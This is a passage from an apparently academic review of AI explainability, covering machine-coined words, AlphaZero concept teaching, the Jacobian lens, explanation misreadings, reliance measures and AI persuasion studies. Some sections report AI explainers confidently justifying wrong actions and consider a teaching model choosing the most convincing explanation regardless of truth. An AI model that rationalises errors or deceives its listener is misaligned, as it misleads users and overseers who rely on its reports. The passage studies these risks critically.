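Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Although "lack" seemed unrelated to short answers, they tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer", and Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it shortens models' answers but no English speaker would take it to mean "brief".

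This is a serious problem for using self-verbalization as an explanation. Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description changes a model's behaviour, and "lack" does that. If the ward's alert gave "lack" as its reason, the nurse would learn nothing, or she might guess that the patient lacked something, such as oxygen.

A readable description with a high score can still mislead. The description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made the model's answers more wrong than the training examples were. Its instructions were to reply with a random word or string of characters, leave answers unfinished, or misspell things. A reader would probably conclude that the word meant "gibberish", but the researchers had trained it on incorrect answers.

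Plug-in evaluation is better at exposing bad descriptions. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the model produced the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which are unrelated to "like". The researchers had started from the embedding of "single", so the synonyms apparently still described that starting point. None of the four changed Gemma's behaviour by more than 5%, so the test correctly marked them as failures.

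A description meant for people should also be tested on people. Researchers could show people the description and a set of new answers, then ask which answers the word would produce. If they do no better than people who never saw the description, the description hasn't taught them the concept, even if it controls the model well.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess research that introduced no new words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

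Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through many possible continuations and settles on the one it rates best. The researchers compared this line of play with worse lines from the same search and recorded the activity inside the network at each step. They represented a concept as a vector v, which is a direction in that activity, and found it by solving:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

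Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same step of a worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present at each step of the chosen line as at the same step of the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

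This method produces many vectors, most of which aren't worth teaching. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether another AI system could learn each concept. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the examples shared something specific. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

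They then filtered for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct each vector better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games or on human games. They kept only the vectors that fitted AlphaZero's games better, which removed a further 27.1% of the remaining vectors. This tests novelty only indirectly. It shows that an idea is less typical of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and rarely get to use it.

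Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described any concept to them.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, where Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and only then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, provokes a pawn move that weakens the defences around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. Without the weakness, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles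 for this concept before the training and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

All four grandmasters improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average can't produce one below about 0.32. Even at 0.32, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

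A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, without teaching them any concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that top players look for such moves anyway. They could have settled it by training some grandmasters on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the AI students. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Its results make it plausible that experts can learn a machine's concepts from examples, but they provide little evidence about how often experts can, and none about nurses or loan applicants.

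*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that puts space on the board ahead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards because it let Black try to keep an extra pawn. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. If so, these players knew the concept but gave it too little weight, and a better name for it wouldn't have helped.

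Most of these concepts have no good name. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as a mixture of exploiting weaknesses, improving the position of one's pieces and restricting the opponent, and they admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. They say that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one.

### What a model can put into words

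Self-verbalization depends on a model being able to describe its internal activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how much of that activity is available for such descriptions, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a given internal state disposes the model to produce, either now or later. For each layer of the network they compute:

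J = the average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The fraction measures how much a small change in the model's state at that layer would change its state at the last layer, where the model picks its next word. J is the average of this fraction over a thousand varied texts, so it captures a general readiness to use a word, beyond what one context calls for. Applying J to a state gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", though that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

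To test whether these directions affect what the model says more than others do, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's internal representation of a concept in two. One part contained the directions that the lens links to words, and accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in the representation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the word-linked part with that of another sport brought the new sport into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the rest of the representation instead.

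A model can also use information that isn't in this verbalizable form. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with short lines, it broke the lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the lens showed numbers and the model answered "46". Altering the numbers changed that answer to "65", but a similar alteration didn't change where the model broke its lines.

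This is a reason for caution about faithfulness. If someone asks a model why it ended a line where it did, the question itself may lead the model to put a number into a form it can report, but the model may have placed the line break in another way. The number could be correct and still not describe the process the person asked about.

The 6–7% is a share of the variation in representations of concepts that people can already name, such as sports, so the findings don't show that most of a model's knowledge is beyond words. The lens lists only words that are single units in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. A concept with no name might therefore appear as a loose group of related words, or not at all. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's systems.

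### Would ordinary words be enough?

Critics of coining new words can point out that AI systems already share many human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program's network, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably share far more. People also often extend their knowledge without new words, by combining old ones into a longer description.

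Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept may be describable at length, but argue that long descriptions get in the way. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they couldn't form words such as "houseboat" or "courthouse". Schut and colleagues add that researchers who search a network for human concepts can find only what people already know. McGrath's result shows a large overlap between human concepts and the network's, but not which other concepts the network has.

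The neologism experiments partly support the critics. Descriptions in ordinary English scored 83% on average, not far behind the new words' 92%. The main exception was the frequent use of "like", where the description scored 32%. An English speaker could have explained that concept in five words, so the low score reflects the method of getting the description rather than a limit of English. A fairer test would use concepts that researchers had extracted from a model without knowing what they were, as Schut and colleagues did in chess.

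If a plain description exists, whether a new word is worth learning depends on how often people will use it. Grandmasters who analyse games together every week would benefit from a short name for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre. Someone applying for one loan should get a sentence in ordinary English, even a long one, rather than have to learn the bank's private vocabulary.

Another objection is that the problem will solve itself, because larger models keep getting better at human tasks and will eventually think as people do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that this trend holds only until machines match human ability. A system that does things no human can do is likely to rely on concepts no human has, so machine and human thinking should diverge again. Their reply is plausible for chess and Go, where this has arguably happened. It is less certain for language models, which could surpass people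 by using familiar concepts faster and more reliably.

Some researchers would map a network's workings in complete detail instead of describing them in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that this would produce understanding. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, they note, but the map alone doesn't explain how the worm behaves.

### Labels that give a false sense of understanding

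A name can make people feel they understand something when they don't. The nurse might see the developers' label every night for a month, use it with colleagues, and still not know which patients it applies to. The label could then do more harm than calling it an "unknown pattern", because she would stop asking what it meant.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would reply that familiar words are more dangerous. If the developers had called the pattern "stress", the nurse would have assumed that she knew what it meant. With an unfamiliar word, she at least knows that she has something to learn. But this works only while the word is unfamiliar, and people are supposed to get used to a neologism. Users may also forget the small M on "sentiment" long before anyone works out how the machine's concept differs from the human one.

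Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also concede that neologisms don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to get something useful from the model. For example, if a model's idea of a good answer matches a person's except that its answers are too long, the person can ask for "good" answers that are short and easily check the result. That standard suits someone instructing a model, but it's less helpful to an overseer, who needs to know whether the word describes what the system actually did.

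The grandmasters' final phase is a better safeguard because it required them to apply each concept to positions they hadn't seen. The hospital could likewise show the nurse records of past patients and ask which ones fit the pattern. If she does no better than before the training, the label is giving her false confidence, and the hospital should withdraw it or teach the concept differently.

### Concepts that cost too much to learn

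Some concepts may be learnable in principle but not worth the effort. Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, notes that the best chess programs often play in ways "too far past the human frontier" for people to fully understand. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), he expects something similar in science, where AI systems may produce findings faster than people can absorb them, and in concepts that don't match human ones. He worries that useful discoveries will go unused because no laboratory or regulator can interpret them. He proposes a "translation layer" between AI research and human research, including systems built to explain findings instead of making new ones.

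His examples suggest that people can often benefit from things they don't fully understand. Today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with chess programs whose moves they only partly understand. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. But Carter points out that metformin came from a long series of human experiments and clinical trials, which gave people other reasons to rely on it. A new finding from an AI system might have no such history.

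Supporters of new concepts can answer part of the objection by choosing carefully what to teach. The filters in the AlphaZero study discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before a grandmaster saw any, and Vygotsky's zone of proximal development is a reason to teach each concept to people who are nearly ready for it. This selection reduces the effort of teaching, but it leaves the hardest concepts untaught, and these may include some of the most important.

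Learning a new concept from an AI system still takes considerable effort. Some of the best chess players in the world studied AlphaZero's solutions at length and then got about half of the new puzzles right. The nurse has less time, a wider range of duties and no reason to become an expert in one alert. Her hospital might do better to use past cases to teach the pattern to a few intensive care specialists, and give everyone else an alert that tells them in plain English which observations to take.

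## What helps when people misread an explanation?

A plain-English alert can still mislead readers. The nurse who blamed the blood pressure medicine for her patient's illness knew every word on the list of reasons and felt sure she had understood it, so asking her whether the explanation was clear would not have revealed the mistake.

### Detecting a misreading

Researchers often test understanding by forward simulation, in which people study a model's decisions and explanations and then predict its decisions in new cases. The hospital could show the nurse past patients, as in the test of whether she had learned the unnamed pattern, but ask her which ones the system flagged. If she does much better than chance, she has probably learned something about how the system behaves.

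But people can predict an AI's decisions well without understanding them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier experiments used images, which participants could judge for themselves. Its experiment used abstract curves to prevent this. Among participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern behind the decisions. Nine named a wrong pattern and two reported none, though some of these 11 may have grasped the pattern without being able to describe it.

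Forward simulation also misses false beliefs that don't affect the prediction. The nurse could correctly predict that the system will flag patients who take this medicine and still believe that the medicine is harming them.

Scope questions can catch that mistake. They ask for something the explanation can't establish and offer "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer. The nurse might be asked whether the medicine is making this patient ill. Someone who always answers "cannot tell" gets every scope question right, so testers have to mix in questions that the explanation does answer and score the two kinds separately. Another weakness is that the printed option reminds people that explanations have limits, a reminder the nurse wouldn't get on the ward.

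Expertise doesn't reliably prevent misreading. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use two popular explanation tools on a model that predicted income. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong with the spike. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

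In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no more likely to voice suspicions, and generally still considered the model ready to use. Kaur told MIT Technology Review, in *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), that she was surprised that people invented stories to justify oddities in the data.

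### How people fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied where such stories come from by interviewing nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. Each looked at an AI system's decision about Alex, a fictional customer who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31.

The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time: a feature importance chart, a counterfactual explanation with the smallest changes that would have raised Alex's score, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows how the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed fixed. After each explanation, the interviewees answered four questions using only what it showed. The table shows which questions each explanation could answer and, for those it couldn't, how many interviewees inferred an answer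 anyway.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts mattered most? | Answers it | 7 of 9 inferred | 9 of 9 inferred |
| Did this fact help or hurt Alex's score? | Answers it | 4 of 9 inferred | 6 of 9 inferred |
| What would happen if this number rose? | 4 of 9 inferred | 1 of 9 inferred | Answers it |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 inferred | Answers it | Answers it |

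The interviewees generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain what they wanted, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption about how it worked. For instance, many assumed that the facts in the smallest set of changes were the most important ones. All nine also assumed that Alex's ICE curves would hold for other customers.

One interviewee said of the feature importance chart that three features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". A small made-up model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the model adds up separate points for each fact about a customer, and f(n) is the number of points it gives for having n existing loans. The bar for loans then shows:

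contribution = f(n) − the average of f across all customers

Suppose the model penalises both an empty credit history and heavy borrowing, so that f(n) is 5 for no loans, 20 for two loans and 5 for four. If the average is 13, a customer with no loans and a customer with four both get a bar of 5 − 13 = −8. By the interviewee's rule, both should borrow more. Two loans would help the customer who has none, but the customer with four needs to pay two off. Because their bars are identical, they would need something like an ICE plot to see whether to borrow or repay.

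Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations leaky, after the "leaky abstractions" of software engineering, which hide details that programmers turn out to need. An explanation leaks when a reader can't interpret it correctly for her purpose without knowing something it leaves out. The same chart may be adequate for one question and leaky for another. This kind of failure requires both a hidden detail and a reader who guesses at it, so it doesn't fit easily into Bove and colleagues' typology, which places failures on either the system's side or the user's.

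### Why more explanations didn't help

People may guess because information is missing, so one remedy is to supply it. The researchers next showed the interviewees all three explanations on one screen, which together answered all four questions. Many interviewees stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive. One had wrongly inferred from the ICE plot which facts mattered most. The feature importance chart seemed to match this inference, and the interviewee took the match as proof that the plot could be read that way. Another interviewee said they could not make sense of the feature importance chart and ignored it.

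A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better. One interviewee asked for more information about feature importance, received a chart for the whole model, and was confused that its ranking differed from the one in Alex's chart. The new chart was correct, but the chatbot hadn't explained that it showed something different from Alex's. Another interviewee read the feature importance explanation but still believed that the facts in the counterfactual were the important ones.

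Explanation tools can also make professionals less accurate. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model. Those working without explanation tools answered 59% correctly on average, while the four groups with tools averaged between 41% and 44%. People without tools spent about 20 minutes on the questions, and the others spent between three and five minutes. The researchers conclude that the tools' charts encouraged people to settle for the first plausible answer. Interactive tools, which let users change inputs and compare cases, took more effort and didn't improve accuracy, though the researchers had hoped they would make people think harder.

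Some of this gap may come from the questions. Some wrong answers were chosen to look obvious to someone reading the charts, a temptation that people without charts mostly didn't face. Even so, the practitioners' job is to look past an obvious reading, and the tools evidently didn't help them do it.

### Stating the scope and answering the question

Research on teaching offers a better approach. Students often keep a misconception when a teacher merely gives them the right information. They are more likely to give it up if a text names the mistaken belief, explains why it is wrong and provides an alternative. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi built a chatbot, also called Explanation Navigator, that applies this idea in two corrective steps:

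1. It states the scope of the explanation on the screen, and says why that explanation can't answer the user's question.
2. It supplies a complementary explanation that can answer the question, and says why this one is suitable.

To decide when to do this, a language model infers what the user wants to learn and compares it with a prepared description of the current explanation's purpose, method and limits. Ordinary software then produces the charts and numbers, which reduces the risk that the language model makes them up. If the interviewee in the example above had asked how Alex should change a fact with a negative bar, the chatbot could have replied that the bar shows how the current value affected the score, not how another value would affect it. It could then have shown the ICE plot. The chatbot mentions only the limit relevant to the question, because users given a full list would have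 to work out which one mattered.

The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either feature importance charts or ICE plots. For each type of explanation, one group got a short note about it, a second could question a version of the chatbot that only stated the scope, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new customers without the chatbot's help. Six of these questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the table shows how often people correctly answered "cannot tell" to those six.

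| What people had | Feature importance | ICE plot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the scope | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave a complementary explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These gains are large, and they don't seem to come from a habit of answering "cannot tell", because people with the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. Their scores on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance and by 13.4 percentage points for ICE plots.

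It's less clear how much each step contributed. People with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than those without one, so some of the benefit of stating the scope may have come from extra time with the explanations. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time, which makes the benefit of adding a complementary explanation more convincing. But because no group received complementary explanations without a statement of scope, the evidence that both are necessary rests partly on the nine interviews. The test also came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show whether people would remember the lesson a month later.

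People rated feature importance charts as less detailed after the chatbot pointed out only the charts' limits, but the full version removed this effect. A hospital that adds only a disclaimer to its alerts may make nurses more cautious without answering their question.

The nurse could see a note beside the medicine explaining that it raised the patient's score but may not be causing his illness. Finding out what is making him ill is harder, because no explanation of the model can establish that. She needs an examination, a blood test or a conversation with the pharmacist, and the alert could suggest one of these instead of showing another chart.

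Even with the full chatbot, people drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the questions that tested for them. The study covered only one credit scenario and two kinds of explanation. Nurses and other specialists may bring different assumptions, which whoever prepares the chatbot's description would have to anticipate.

### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Every explanation in the Alex study came from an established method, so the researchers could attribute misreadings to the readers' inferences. In practice, the explanation itself may also be wrong. Baer and colleagues tested how much this affects understanding by making explanations wrong by known amounts.

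In one study, 200 people saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak or valley somewhere along each line determined its class, but random ups and downs of similar size made it hard to spot. A coloured band showed the region the AI had supposedly used, but people still had to learn for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other.

Each participant saw bands at one level of correctness, either 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. At 100%, the band covered the right region. At the lower levels, the researchers shifted it so that only that percentage of the band lay in the right region. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of those 20 right.

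| Correctness of the explanation | Average predictions correct | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues take these results as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

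Correct explanations helped some people a great deal and others hardly at all, a difference the averages don't show. With fully correct bands, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When only 70% or 55% of the bands were correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Some participants described only the coloured band when asked what the AI looked for, which suggests they never learned to look at the line beneath it. More accurate bands wouldn't have helped them, but a sentence telling them to compare the shapes inside the bands might have.

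People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they understood the AI. When the explanations were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the explanations were fully correct. The ratings tracked the accuracy of people's predictions only when the explanations were fully correct, and then mainly among people who predicted well. An organisation that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore learn least about the users who predicted poorly and so most needed help.

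The experiment gives developers a reason to fix badly wrong explanations before teaching anyone to read them. It doesn't establish what score is good enough, because real explanation methods make other kinds of mistakes. No group worked without an explanation, so a band that is 55% correct may be useless or even harmful if it draws people's eyes to the wrong place.

### Explanations that read well and are wrong

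Fluent explanations from a language model are much less likely to make readers hesitate than a coloured band, which can look unfamiliar. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested GPT-4o, Claude-3-Opus and a Gemini model as explainers for a program that adjusts electricity generation to demand. After each action, the explainer wrote a sentence about why the program had taken it.

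When the researchers gave the program false readings of demand, none of the 30 explanations contained any doubt about them. Another test used cases where the program had moved generation in the wrong direction despite having a better option. The explainers justified between 80% and 95% of these actions, depending on the model. Their explanations cited correct numbers but described poor choices as cautious or as sensible responses to the forecast.

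The instructions partly account for this. The researchers asked why the program chose the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and told the explainers to leave out the mathematics. They argue that real deployments use such instructions, but they didn't try a neutral version. They used only 20 wrong actions per model, and all three models are now old. The false readings may also have been too close to the true ones for any simple check to catch. The study didn't test human operators, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have believed the explanations.

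When an explanation gives the program's reason for an action, a busy operator could easily mistake it for an assessment of whether the action was right. Raval and colleagues propose asking the explainer whether the evidence justified the action, or making it compare the action with the next-best option. They haven't tested either idea, but both would at least answer the question the operator probably has in mind.

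### A model that teaches its listener

Explanation Navigator corrects mistakes that its designers anticipated. A more ambitious model would find out what a particular listener believes and teach her accordingly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues call this agentic interpretability in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). By their definition, the model offers help without waiting for the right question, develops its explanation over a conversation, and keeps track of what the listener knows so that she can form a better picture of the model in return.

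Kim and colleagues contrast this teaching approach with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's inner workings. A chart from an inspective method is the same for every reader. A teaching model could ask the nurse what she thinks the medicine's place on the list means, learn that she blames the medicine, and correct that belief before she calls the doctor. It could skip the lesson for a colleague who already understood the list. Kim and colleagues also imagine a version of AlphaZero that talks with each chess player to work out which puzzles they are ready for.

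The approach might therefore help with misreadings that no designer foresaw, and with the people in Baer and colleagues' experiment who did not benefit from a correct explanation. But the paper argues for a research programme, and its examples are hypothetical. The idea will be hard to test because every conversation is different, which makes results difficult to repeat. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners during development, but they accept that the aim is to teach real people.

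A conversation also leaves nothing that others can easily inspect. Two nurses might get different explanations of the same alert, and their manager would have seen neither. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. People could then compare what they had learned, though the summary could repeat the model's errors.

The most serious objection is that the model may mislead the person it is teaching. A model that knows what its listener believes can choose the explanation most likely to convince her, whether or not it is true. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may be the wrong tool if a model is uncooperative or successfully deceptive, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. They also argue that long questioning makes a lie harder to sustain, especially if researchers alter the model's internals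 while it explains itself and check whether its explanation still fits. They haven't tested this either, and a nurse on a night shift has no way to run such a check.

Even an honest explanation can mislead, because models often can't accurately report why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who form perfect sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. They propose that the person and the model work out the reasons together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and both examining what the model does. This is safer than just asking the model for its reasons, because the person can check those reasons against its behaviour.

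The same caution applies to the design of the teacher. It seems best to use the language model for what it does well, finding out what the listener believes and putting answers in words she can follow, and to take the facts from software that measures the system directly, as Explanation Navigator does. Someone other than the teacher should also set the final test, because a teacher that marked answers by its own account of the system would count its own mistakes as correct. For the nurse, the hospital could compare her predictions with the alerts the system raised for past patients.

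## What helps people give an explanation the right weight?

A nurse who understands an alert still has to decide how much to believe it. Anything that makes her more willing to follow alerts may lead her to ignore fewer correct ones but also to follow more wrong ones, so researchers need to measure the two errors separately.

### Measuring both errors

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The measures count only cases where the two disagreed and one of them was right:

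switching rate = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

resistance rate = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes this problem.

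Suppose the hospital tests a new explanation on 60 past patients about whom the nurse and the system disagreed. The system was right about 40 of them and the nurse about 20.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse wrong, system right: she switches | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Nurse right, system wrong: she resists | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Final decisions that are correct | 38 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
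| Final decisions that follow the system | 42 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

The explanation leads to six new correct decisions and four new mistakes, a net gain of two. The nurse now gets 40 right, the same number as if she had copied the system every time. If the system had been right about 20 of these patients and the nurse about 40, the same percentages would have produced three new correct decisions and eight new mistakes. At these rates, the explanation increases the number of correct decisions only if the system is right in more than four of every seven disagreements. Even a net gain of two may not be worthwhile if the new mistakes are missed infections and the mistakes it prevents are unnecessary blood tests.

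In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw an AI's verdict on each of 16 reviews, and about half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict most. People switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time without the highlighting and 38.9% with it. They resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time without it and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

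The researchers conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have significantly lowered resistance. This conclusion seems too strong, since their test statistic implies that resistance could have fallen by about 10 percentage points or risen by about 5. The loss in resistance may therefore be as large as the gain. People also did not do significantly better with the AI's help than people had done alone.

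Other experiments have found the trade-off more clearly. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples produced more switching than explanations based on features alone, but less resistance than no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But they did not lead people to override wrong advice more often (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The researchers warn against taking the gain as a sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

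One weakness of these measures is that they grade each decision by how it turned out. If a system is right 95% of the time and the nurse can't spot the exceptions, following it is sensible, yet she may be marked down for overreliance each time it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore separates outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the AI was a good policy given what the person could know. The measures also require people to answer before they see the advice, which may itself make them think harder. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as one of three main approaches to measuring reliance and finds limited research on how valid they are across fields.

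### Persuasion without better judgement

In the ward example, the explanation led the nurse to follow the system for 52 patients instead of 42. A hospital that counted only how often the nurse followed the system would have called the explanation a great success. Research on persuasion suggests that people can become much more willing to accept an AI's claims without getting better at judging them.

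In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters.

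The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

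Listeners were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

This experiment can't yield a switching or resistance rate, because opinions on policy can't be scored as right or wrong. The link between claims and persuasion rests partly on a correlation across 13 groups, although the test with shorter messages supports it. Still, the experiment gives the hospital reason to worry that nurses would follow an alert with twelve reasons more often than one with three, even if the nine extra reasons were false.

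The AI's persuasive effect mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That fading helps little on a ward, where the nurse acts within minutes. A further experiment showed that the AI changed people's actions as well as their stated opinions. After a conversation, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than that group.

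### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that explanations rarely cure automation bias because people form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of examining each explanation. The mere presence of explanations can improve that impression.

Their remedy is the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. To test the idea with AI advice, the researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient in each with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and explained its suggested replacements by listing how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it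 would taste.

Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used a version with one of three forcing functions:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice first, and could then revise it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

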